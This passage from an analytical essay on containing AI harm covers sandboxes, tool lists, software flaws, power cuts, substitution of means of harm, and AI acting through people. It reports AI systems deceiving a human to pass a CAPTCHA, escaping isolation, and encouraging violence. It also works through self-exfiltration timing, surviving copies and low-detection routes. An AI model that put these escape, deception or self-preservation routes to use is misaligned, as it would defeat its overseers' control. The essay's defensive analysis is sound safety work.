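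A sandbox has to restrict both file access and internet access. An agent that can reach the internet can send out any secret it finds in a file, and one that can change system files may be able to switch its internet connection back on.

The contributors also put least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents, and they want permissions to change with the task. An agent that has finished reading invoices would lose access to them and need fresh authorization for anything outside its next job. In the warehouse, this would reduce how much the AI can reach at any one moment, but it would reduce the total over a month much less, because the AI could copy what it learned in one job and use it in another.

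Another suggestion is to use a model no more capable than the job requires. A weaker model doesn't change the calculated limit, but it is less likely to find an arrow that the operators left out of their drawing.

The guidance on agents covers those that malfunction or that someone has hijacked or misused. It explicitly excludes agents that work exactly as their engineers built them and effectively pursue misaligned goals. This omission matters for any measure that needs the agent's cooperation, such as relying on it to pause and ask before a risky step, but it hardly matters for withholding a network connection, which restricts the agent whatever its aims are.

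### How many tools act on the world?

A list of permitted tools restricts an AI only if the tools are narrow. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available tools that developers created for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. The study used a language model to sort the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and those that act on the world, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Human experts agreed with the model's classifications 81% of the time.

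Tools that act made up 36% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over 16 months. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser or run any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that can act. The number of published packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

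A download only records an installation, so the 65% doesn't measure the share of agents' actions that change something. Stein could match about a fifth of the tool packages to download figures, and had to assume that each download used every tool in the package equally. Software developers also dominate the data, and the figures are better evidence of what developers are trying out than of what firms use every day. Most of the tools that take actions support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems.

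The growth of general-purpose tools still weakens lists of permitted tools. A list that permits only a web browser lets the AI reach every site where it can log in or open an account. A tool that runs any code is even broader, because the AI can use it to write the tools that the operator left off the list. Developers already use AI to help write tools, and the share of new tool packages showing signs of this help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

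### Why is a software gate different from a steel one?

An engineer can calculate the load at which a steel bolt will break, and test a few bolts to check. Anyone who wants to break one has to go to it with a suitable tool, and may be seen. Software has no breaking load, and a program that checks passwords may handle a billion requests correctly and then let in someone who sends a request its programmers never thought of. An attacker can often get a copy of the program and try millions of requests in private, and any flaw found in that copy is in all the others.

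An operator's diagram of what an AI can reach will omit any route that depends on an undiscovered software flaw. One advantage of software over steel is that its makers can send a repair to every copy within days.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the layout. Suppose an AI can attack any of 50 programs, each guarding a different store, and each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that the AI can find and use. The chance that at least one of them lets it through is

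1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If a single store is behind three such programs in a row, all three have to fail. If their flaws are independent, the chance of that is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But programs that run on the same operating system share its flaws, so the true figure could be close to 2%.

Now suppose a more capable AI can find a usable flaw in 10% of programs. It has a more than 99% chance of getting through at least one of the 50, and a one in 1,000 chance of getting through three independent ones in a row. It is therefore 125 times as likely as the earlier AI to reach the store behind three programs, even though the programs haven't changed.

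Software gates therefore make harm less likely, but they do not lower the strict upper limit on harm, which assumes that every safeguard the AI can disable will fail. The limits that remain under that assumption include missing cables, plant interlocks that have no program to alter, and small stores of energy.

### Are people fixing flaws as fast as AI finds them?

On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models found under 20% of software flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The CVE list, the standard international public register of software flaws, gained 93,450 entries between January and early November 2026, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That is nearly double the total for all of 2025.

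Anthropic keeps a public ledger, which anyone may reuse, of the possible flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the ledger's figures for 2 November with VulnCheck's interpretation of them.

| Stage | Possible flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
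| Repaired by those maintainers | 629 |

The maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and one in 60 of all those found. VulnCheck gives a lower number of repairs, 217, because it counts only entries marked as fixed in the ledger. Cornelißen points out that maintainers had published repairs for another 412. The gap between flaws found and flaws repaired is widening on either count. By VulnCheck's figures, Anthropic added 11,813 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

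Nobody knows how many of the findings are real vulnerabilities. The outside firms judged 94.2% of those they checked to be valid, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. By contrast, VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, decided that 19 of 34 published reports described no vulnerability, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may help explain its severe tone, but nobody disputes the number of unchecked findings.

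A shortage of people limits how quickly flaws are fixed. Anthropic reports that it lacks the staff to validate what its models find. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, which checks every finding and adds a demonstration before reporting it. Maintainers have repaired 80% of its 120 findings. Careful checking evidently gets flaws fixed, but it is hard to do for 38,000 findings. A repair also protects operators only once they install it.

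VulnCheck identified 442 CVE entries for flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. This is reassuring about criminals but less so about an unaligned AI, which could find a flaw by itself and use it before anyone listed it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they were supposed to be isolated.

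### From computers to a power cut

On 23 December 2015, intruders used computers to disconnect about 30 substations belonging to three Ukrainian distribution companies, cutting off power to some 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within one to six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand, but the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

Most of the stores described so far do harm when something is released from them, but a power cut does harm by withholding energy, much as Haddon attributed frostbite to a lack of heat. The maximum loss so depends on how long the supply is off. The Ukrainian outage amounted to at most 1.35 million customer-hours (225,000 customers × 6 hours). A week-long outage would have amounted to 28 times as many, and the harm would have grown faster than the number of hours as hospitals ran out of generator fuel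 and water pumps stopped.

The hand-operated switches lowered the maximum loss by shortening the outage, although the intruders could still cut off just as many people. Crews could shorten the outage because no computer could override a person standing at the switch. A grid operator that removes such switches to save money, or lets its crews forget how to use them, raises the maximum loss even if the grid's software stays the same.

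The Ukrainian substations were also largely intact. Large transformers can take two years or more to replace, so if an attack destroyed many of them, the crews could not restore power just by switching equipment back on. Like interlocks in a chemical plant, protective devices that take no commands from the network guard against this damage by disconnecting overloaded transformers. Spare transformers shorten the outage if those devices fail.

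### Cutting the AI's own power

An AI also needs electricity, so cutting its power stops it from sending commands to anything it can reach, whatever its aims and however capable it is. No software flaw can keep a processor running without current.

The switch has to cut off backup power as well as the grid, because data centres have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that can run for a day or longer. Staff also need controls that the AI cannot operate, which is a reason not to let an AI manage the power and cooling of the building it runs in.

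Cutting the power does not undo what the AI has already done, such as making payments, and programs it has left on other computers keep running. The model itself remains on the data centre's disks, so the operators can restart it if the alarm turns out to be false. This makes it easier for them to cut the power on suspicion alone.

Shutting down a data centre over a false alarm may mainly harm the building's other users, which could include a hospital that keeps its records there or a bank that processes payments there. The European Union requires operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use every year, but not what the computers are doing. An official who ordered a shutdown might not know what else would stop. If operators listed the essential services in each building beforehand and arranged for them to run elsewhere, officials would have less reason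 to hesitate.

A single copy of a model is harder to detect than a large data centre because it uses much less electricity. A large data centre may draw a gigawatt, but a server that can run one copy of a large model needs only 10 to 15 kilowatts, about as much as five electric kettles. The server would be far below the European reporting threshold, and an electricity company would have no reason to notice it.

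How quickly an AI could send out a copy of itself depends on the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes about 13 minutes. With a cap of one megabit per second on all outgoing data, it would take 93 days, which gives the operators time to notice. But a data centre that sends its customers 1,000 answers a second, each of 4 kilobytes, needs a cap of at least 32 megabits per second. An AI that used all of that capacity could send a copy out in about three days.

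Once copies are running in many places, someone has to switch off every one of them. With n copies at separate sites, and a probability q of shutting each one down in time, the chance of stopping them all is qⁿ if the sites are independent. For 100 copies and a 99% chance at each site, that is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A single surviving copy could then make more.

Shutting down the large sites would still help against harm that takes a lot of computing. An AI that had 50,000 servers and is left with ten can do only a five-thousandth as much work in a day. It would help much less if one copy could do the harm, for instance by using a flaw it had already found or sending an email that somebody will act on. Copies of models that anyone can download already exist on computers all over the world, and no government or company can shut them all down.

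## Does blocking one means of harm lead to another?

Unlike a falling rock stopped by a net, an agent with a goal may look for another route when one is blocked. If operators close an AI's bank account, it might use email to cause the harm they were trying to prevent. Nobody has yet measured how often an unaligned AI would do this, but researchers have studied for decades how people respond when someone blocks a means of harm, particularly in terrorism and suicide.

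### Metal detectors and hostages

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in early 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. There were 11 between 1973 and 1976, and the economist William Landes estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without the screening and the higher chance of arrest.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, and a statistical model in which the number of attacks of each type can depend on recent numbers of the others. It found that after airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. After the US fortified its embassies, fewer attackers seized buildings and held hostages there, but assassinations increased. *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, by Bocchino, reports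 that Enders found other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one.

Some of the substitutes were worse than hijackings. Kidnappings in the 1970s, for example, caused more casualties (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*). Groups could switch from one to the other because both could bring ransom, publicity and the release of prisoners. The metal detectors also became less effective as hijackers adapted. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, when some hijackers carried plastic guns or threatened to ignite bottles of liquid.

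CrimeSolutions' *Metal detectors and security screenings*, a US government assessment, summarizes a review of five studies. On average, tighter airport security led to about six fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The combined change was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they cover many of the same attacks and are only weak confirmation of one another. The totals also count every attack equally, regardless of how many people it killed.

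### Which attackers gave up?

*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) uses detailed records of 828 attempts before 1986 to estimate how each new policy changed the rate of further attempts by terrorists and by other hijackers. After the 1973 measures, the rate was 63% lower for hijackers without a terrorist purpose, many of whom wanted money or a flight to Cuba. The estimated fall for terrorists was 47%, which was not statistically significant.

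This is only weak evidence that terrorists are harder to deter. The terrorist estimate came from just 123 cases, and the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. Dugan and colleagues also counted only hijackings, so their results don't show whether people who gave up hijacking turned to another means of harm. They found that a run of successful hijackings encouraged more attempts. After the 1973 measures, the chance that an attempt on a flight from a US airport would succeed fell from 30% to 5%, which left fewer successes to imitate.

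If attackers who are blocked in one place move to another, the tighter security in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001 should have led to more attacks on American targets abroad. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, found that attacks fell both at home and abroad between 1994 and 2013. They explain that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are occupied with local conflicts, and few can carry out an attack far away. Such groups lost little when American targets became harder to reach, so they did not need a substitute. The United States was also fighting al-Qaida directly in those years, which may account for part of the fall.

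Studies of ordinary crime have had similarly mixed results. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, covers 69 studies that looked for displacement, where a preventive measure causes crime to move or change form, and 38 found it. Another 33 studies looked for the opposite effect, a fall in crime at nearby places or times that the measure did not target, and 30 found signs of it. Displaced crime mostly moved to another location. Far fewer studies found a change of method, which matters more for an AI, and CREST notes that researchers know much less about it.

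### Restricting the means of suicide

Suicide research provides better evidence of how much substitution occurs, because several governments have restricted a common method for a whole population and recorded deaths by every method. Sri Lanka phased out three highly toxic pesticides between 2008 and 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang et al., 2017) found that the country's suicide rate fell by 21%, from 18.3 per 100,000 people in 2011 to 14.3 in 2015. The rate of suicide by pesticide halved, while the rate by all other methods rose by 2%.

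Rates were already declining before the bans, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. There were 495 fewer suicides in 2015 than expected from the earlier trend, a reduction of 14%. Pesticide deaths were 937 below the trend and deaths by other methods were 394 above it. On these figures, other methods offset about 42% of the reduction in pesticide deaths, but the restrictions still prevented hundreds of deaths a year. The three estimates were made separately, so they don't add up exactly. The paper also gives 645 for the rise in other methods, but that is hard to reconcile with the overall fall.

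Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025) followed hospital records up to 2019 in *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka*. Admissions for pesticide poisoning fell by 58.5% between 2012 and 2017, with no sign of a shift to other kinds of poisoning. But the suicide rate among Sri Lankan men has been rising since 2016, and most of the rise comes from a method that hospital records don't capture. The rise could be delayed substitution, or it could have another cause, such as newspaper coverage of that method.

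In a second round of bans between 2013 and 2016, Sri Lanka removed some less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Among patients hospitalized for pesticide poisoning, the share who died then rose slightly, though it stayed well below its level before the first bans. Rubbo and colleagues suggest that more toxic products may have replaced the banned ones, in which case the second round made some poisonings more dangerous.

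Britain replaced its household gas with a much less poisonous kind, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of 62 studies from 26 countries, covers this change. In England and Wales, suicides by gas fell from 10.4 to 1.75 per 100,000 people between 1962–63 and 1970–71. The overall suicide rate fell by a third, from 24.15 to 16.15, so suicides by other methods rose by 0.65 per 100,000. That rise offset less than a tenth of the fall in gas suicides. Another comparison in the review gives a 28% rise in suicides by other methods, so the offset may have been larger.

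The Netherlands made the same change, but its overall suicide rate rose by 31% between 1962 and 1973. Suicides by gas fell by 13.6 per million people, while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone who would have used gas had died by another method, about 60% of the rise in suicides by other methods must have had some other cause.

Lim and colleagues also compared results across 29 restrictions. If people had always switched to an equally deadly method, each death prevented by a restriction would have been matched by one more death from another cause, giving a slope of −1 on their graph. They found a slope of −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. The comparison doesn't adjust for trends that began before each restriction, but it is strong evidence that people don't always make this switch.

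### Why do the results differ?

Whether people switch to another means depends largely on how long the intention lasts. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that suicidal crises are usually short, so an obstacle may delay an attempt until the crisis has passed. Someone who gets through it often does not try again. Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2014) found in *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* that suicide rates fell first among people aged 17 to 25, an age at which self-harm is often impulsive. A terrorist group, by contrast, can keep the same aim for years and recruit new members to pursue it.

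The effect of blocking one means of harm also depends on the alternatives. Groups that lacked the resources for a distant operation did not respond to tighter American security by attacking Americans abroad, even though they were still hostile. A group that could already kidnap people could easily give up hijacking. When the alternative is less deadly than the blocked means, blocking saves lives even if every attacker switches.

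An agent that can plan may also defeat the block itself, which someone acting on impulse has no time to do. The hijackers of the late 1970s had several years to study the metal detectors, and they found weapons the machines did not detect.

### A small model of substitution

The benefit of a block can be written as

B = h − s·h′

Blocking a means of harm reduces total harm as long as s is less than h/h′, where h is the harm the blocked means would have done, s is the share of agents that switch to a substitute, and h′ is the harm the substitute does. For a single agent, s is the chance that it switches.

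Suppose the blocked means would have done $100,000 of damage. The other figures are made up too.

| Agent | Chance of substitution | Harm of the substitute | Benefit of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | 20% | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Persistent, with an equally harmful substitute | 100% | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Persistent, with a more harmful substitute | 100% | $150,000 | −$50,000 |

In Sri Lanka, h corresponds to the 937 pesticide deaths prevented and s·h′ to the 394 additional deaths by other methods. These figures aren't enough to calculate s. Perhaps 42% of people switched to a method that was just as deadly, or more switched to less deadly methods and many survived.

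The last row of the table applies only to an agent for which harm is a side effect. An AI that wanted to do as much damage as possible would start with the most harmful means it could use, so blocking that means could not lead it to a more harmful one. But suppose an AI wants computing time and plans to rent it with its owner's money. If the owner freezes the account, the AI may break into a hospital's servers instead and do far more harm than it would have done by spending the money.

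The upper limit on harm already counts every energy store the AI can reach, so it still holds if the AI switches from a blocked means of harm to another. Removing a store from the AI's reach can only lower the limit or leave it unchanged. The danger is that the AI finds a means of harm the operators left out of their drawing, and blocking the familiar ones gives it a reason to look.

### Is an unaligned AI impulsive or persistent?

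On most of these points, a capable unaligned AI resembles the persistent agent. If training has given a model an unwanted aim, that aim will return each time the operators start the model, even if the model remembers nothing of its last attempt, whereas a crisis passes. Alternatives are often easy to produce in software, because an AI can write a new program in seconds. It can also plan, and it doesn't risk prison or its life as a hijacker does.

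*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on AI alignment, gives a general reason to expect an AI to replace a blocked means of harm with another. An agent that chooses actions by their consequences picks whatever best serves its goal. If its designers forbid that action, the next-best one may be very similar and fall just outside the wording of the ban. Designers can avoid this in noughts and crosses, where they can list every square and check that they have covered all the moves they dislike. In the real world they can't list every action or state exactly what makes an outcome bad. The essay recommends restricting an AI to actions that people have approved in advance. For example, its bank account could allow payments only to a short list of payees, instead of blocking known weapons dealers and leaving the AI free to pay any other seller.

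Early AI agents were poor at finding substitutes. *SCOPE* (2025) describes a system, built partly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that kept trying to access websites that had blocked it. In more than 180 cases, it used up its permitted attempts without trying another source. Agents have since improved a great deal, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### What does a detour cost?

A detour takes time and effort even for a persistent planner, and the planner may be caught on the way. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this burden by giving AI agents 327 shopping-related tasks and a library of 1,665 software tools. An agent had to search for useful tools and link at least five of them to reach an answer. In some trials, the researchers replaced tools the agent needed with ones that returned an error, gave a useless answer or did something slightly different,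 but they always left at least one route to the answer.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of the tasks with nothing blocked and about 30% when only one route remained. When that route was the longest one, it completed 11.4%, so the blocks stopped it in more than three-quarters of the tasks it could otherwise have done, although a solution always existed. Agents had particular trouble when a tool failed without an error message, so a gate that explains why it refused a request may help an AI get round it. These agents were not trying to do harm, and long detours will probably reduce newer models' completion rates less. The test didn't measure whether a human supervisor would have noticed the detours.

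The chance of being noticed can change the sign of B. Take the persistent agent with the more harmful substitute, and suppose that reaching it takes ten extra steps. If at each step there is a 10% chance that someone notices and stops the agent, the chance that it gets through is

s = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The net benefit of the block is then $100,000 − 0.35 × $150,000, or about $48,000, whereas before it did $50,000 more harm than good. But a careful planner would choose steps that attract little attention. If the chance of being caught at each step is only 2%, the agent gets through undetected 82% of the time, and the block again does more harm than good, by about $23,000.

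Blocking one route gives people time to respond only if the AI's next route is slow enough and someone is watching. An AI that has to order a machine part and wait for delivery gives operators days to notice, while one that tries a thousand stolen passwords may finish before anyone reads the first alert. Operators gain most from blocking the fast, hard-to-detect routes first, because the remaining ones will be slower or easier to see.

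Operators can also cut off resources that many means of harm depend on. Enders argued, as Bocchino reports, that guarding particular targets does little against terrorism, while cutting off money, weapons and recruits reduces every kind of attack. For an AI, the shared resources include money, computing power and its network connection. Cutting the network connection takes away its email, bank account and web access together, whereas removing a robot arm leaves them all in place. Reducing the hazard itself works in a similar way, because no route then leads to the original harm. Britain did this when it made the gas in every home less poisonous.

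People with access can still provide a way around technical security measures. CREST reports that when the port of Rotterdam tightened its security against cocaine smuggling, port employees became involved in the trafficking by helping smugglers past the checks or giving them information and access cards.

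## Can an AI cause harm through people alone?

The main objection to limiting actuators is that an AI with no robot, bank account or password can still do great harm if people who have these things read its messages and act on them. In the warehouse example, an AI with only an email account could cause $7 million of damage and kill 40 people, because a finance manager and a refrigeration engineer might do what it asked. A public chatbot has far more readers, and if any of them might act on what it writes, the upper limit on harm becomes too high to be useful.

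*Memetic Judo #2*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI without a body could still act through people, just as a dictator who cannot invade a country alone can get others to do it. The post lists people who might help such an AI: remote workers who don't know who employs them, users who think the AI is on their side, victims of blackmail, and people who want to do harm themselves.

The AI may need very little from each person it uses. *Hacking humans*, a short post, distinguishes getting a person to do one specific thing from changing the person's values and from taking over their will entirely. Opening an ammonia valve takes one action, and the engineer who opens it can keep his values and believe he is carrying out a test.

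The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists social manipulation among the abilities that would make an AI powerful, because the AI could use it to recruit supporters, persuade its guards to release it and influence governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restate the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect an AI much more capable than humans to find people to do physical work for it and pay them with money it has earned, stolen or been given.

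Both books are about an AI far more capable than any that exists, so studies of present systems can test only weaker versions of the claim. The evidence differs depending on whether people do what the AI wants for pay, because it persuaded them, because they are attached to it, or because its advice is useful.

### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to settle part of the question with a game. He had been arguing with people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe on sealed hardware with only a text channel to its programmers. In each game, one of them played the guard and Yudkowsky played the AI. They talked online for at least two hours, and if the guard had not agreed to release the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the first game or $20 in the second. Yudkowsky won both. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games for higher stakes, of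 which he won the first and lost the other two.

Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five would be weak evidence even from a proper experiment, because they are consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players also kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check what changed the guards' minds. And the guards knew they were releasing a man at a keyboard, which might have made them more or less willing to give in.

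The rules he published after the second game excluded most of the ways a real AI might use people. The player acting as the AI could not offer real money. Tricking the guard into typing the words of release did not count, and neither did getting the guard to accept a blueprint for a machine that would let the AI escape. In other ways the rules favoured the AI. A single guard had sole authority to release it, could not consult friends and had to keep talking until the time was up. A real operator could require several guards to agree, and could have one of them read the transcripts without the AI knowing about that guard. The games are a reason not to rely on a single guard, but they don't show how often persuasion would work.

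### Hiring people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people, offer them tasks and pay them. By the company's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up when JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) appeared in July. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions data collection and an AI-managed laundromat.

The completed jobs that Pérez Colomé describes in *Hire a human* (2026) are small and odd. Someone earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. The employer was really an artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try the site. Someone else earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes, and the listing didn't include a reason.

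Nobody knows how many of the listings come from an AI acting on its own initiative. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) studied 779 listings from the end of May, of which 676 were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. These labels are unreliable. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks. The site labelled 300 of them as human, but 99 had arrived through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so the 99 may include some human employers.

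Some listings asked for things that an unaligned AI might want. One account on a software channel offered $90 for the design of a robot body, with exact dimensions and holes for a camera, and 31 people applied. Other employers wanted workers to open email accounts in bulk, or to impersonate somebody in job interviews. A listing that offered $60 for help with one-time login codes drew 79 applications. Many strangers were evidently willing to consider a dubious job, though applying doesn't prove that they would have done it.

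Few of them were hired. Employers had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of the 12,049 places in the 303 listings, depending on which of Mehta and Deshkumar's conflicting figures is used. Employers had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings in YeckehZaare's sample. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

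An older test shows how an AI can get past a security check by paying a person to do a small task. In 2023, testers at the Alignment Research Center had OpenAI's GPT-4 ask a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had to operate the website for GPT-4, but newer agents can do this themselves.

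So an AI can pay people to do small tasks that look harmless. The median price in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample was $25 per worker, and at that price $20,000 buys 800 tasks. An AI that hires people it cannot see also has to check their work. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of listings included a request for a photograph and 27% included one for a video, but a worker could fake either.

Payment is the easiest of the four routes to limit, because a cap on what an AI can spend also limits whom it can hire. A list of permitted payees can prevent hiring altogether. Strangers hired through a website also bring little access. They can photograph an ammonia plant from the road, but they can't get to its valves. To gain that access, the AI would have to bribe an employee, who would risk losing their job.

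### Changing opinions

Researchers have tested persuasion much more thoroughly than payment. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025), tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue did so by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

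Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans rated the presidential candidates out of 100, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of them. Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking with a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking with a pro-Harris one (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The shifts in Canada and Poland were around ten points. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in a real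 campaign is uncertain.

Personal details seemed to make GPT-4 more persuasive in an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The researchers had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. When they gave GPT-4 its opponent's age, gender, politics and similar details, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in a debate between two people. Without those details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage.

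None of this shows how AI compares with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with increasingly skilled people on ten questions of British policy. The table gives the average change in agreement on a scale of 0 to 100, relative to people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
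|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had picked the issues themselves, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

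The researchers then made the AI write at a debater's pace, with about 50 words a message and a minute and a half for each reply. Normally it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. The restriction reduced its persuasive effect by about four points and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. Limiting an actuator, in this case the speed and length of messages, can therefore weaken persuasion as well. But the AI was still as persuasive as a well-coached debating champion, and an operator who wants a useful assistant will not want replies this short and slow.

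### From opinion to action

A finance manager can come to view a payment slightly more favorably without making it. Most persuasion studies measure only opinions, but a few have measured what people do next.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked with an AI for about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and email address. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Its effects on money and effort were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave an extra 8 pence to the organization behind the petition and made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that raised money for it.

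The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Supplying information was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation.

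They also found that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had disagreed, but won signatures mostly among people who already agreed. If this holds for other kinds of action, it will be hard for an AI to talk someone into an outrageous act, and much easier to get them to do something they are already inclined to do. The refrigeration engineer opens valves every week, so an AI would not need to change his opinions to get him to open one more. It would only need to send him a message that makes this look like part of the job.

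Two other experiments measured actions more relevant to this question. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and the AI was more than three times as effective at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Fred Heiding and colleagues reported in 2024 that 54% of recipients clicked a link in phishing emails that an AI had researched and written by itself. Human experts' emails did equally well, while only 12% of recipients clicked a link in ordinary junk email. Such a click can give an intruder a password. The trial had only 101 participants.

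Signing a petition, giving a few pence and clicking a link take very little effort or money. Nobody has tested whether an AI can talk people into something that would ruin them or kill others, and no ethics board would allow such a test. The evidence about such acts comes from individual cases, in which the person had usually been talking to the AI over a much longer period than seven minutes.

### People who grow attached

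On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it about his plan, it encouraged him. In 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years. Chail was mentally ill and had formed the intention before he met the chatbot, so the case fits the pattern in the petition experiments, where AI mainly moved people who were already inclined to act.

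Attachment can also lead many people to act together. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users liked for its warmth. They protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite new petitions, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

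The campaign delayed the model's removal by about six months. There is no sign that GPT-4o planned it, but a model with the goal of staying in service would have been well placed to organise such a campaign, since it was already talking with each of these users every day. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, a tenth of one per cent of them is hundreds of thousands of people. Most of them control nothing dangerous, but an AI looking for help would need only the few who do.

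Admirers of the bot Truth Terminal gave it money. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, set it up in 2024 to post on X. That July the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October a stranger created a cryptocurrency named after one of the bot's favourite jokes, the bot promoted it, and its total value later passed $1 billion. People had sent some of the tokens to the bot's wallet, which at its peak held tens of millions of dollars on paper.

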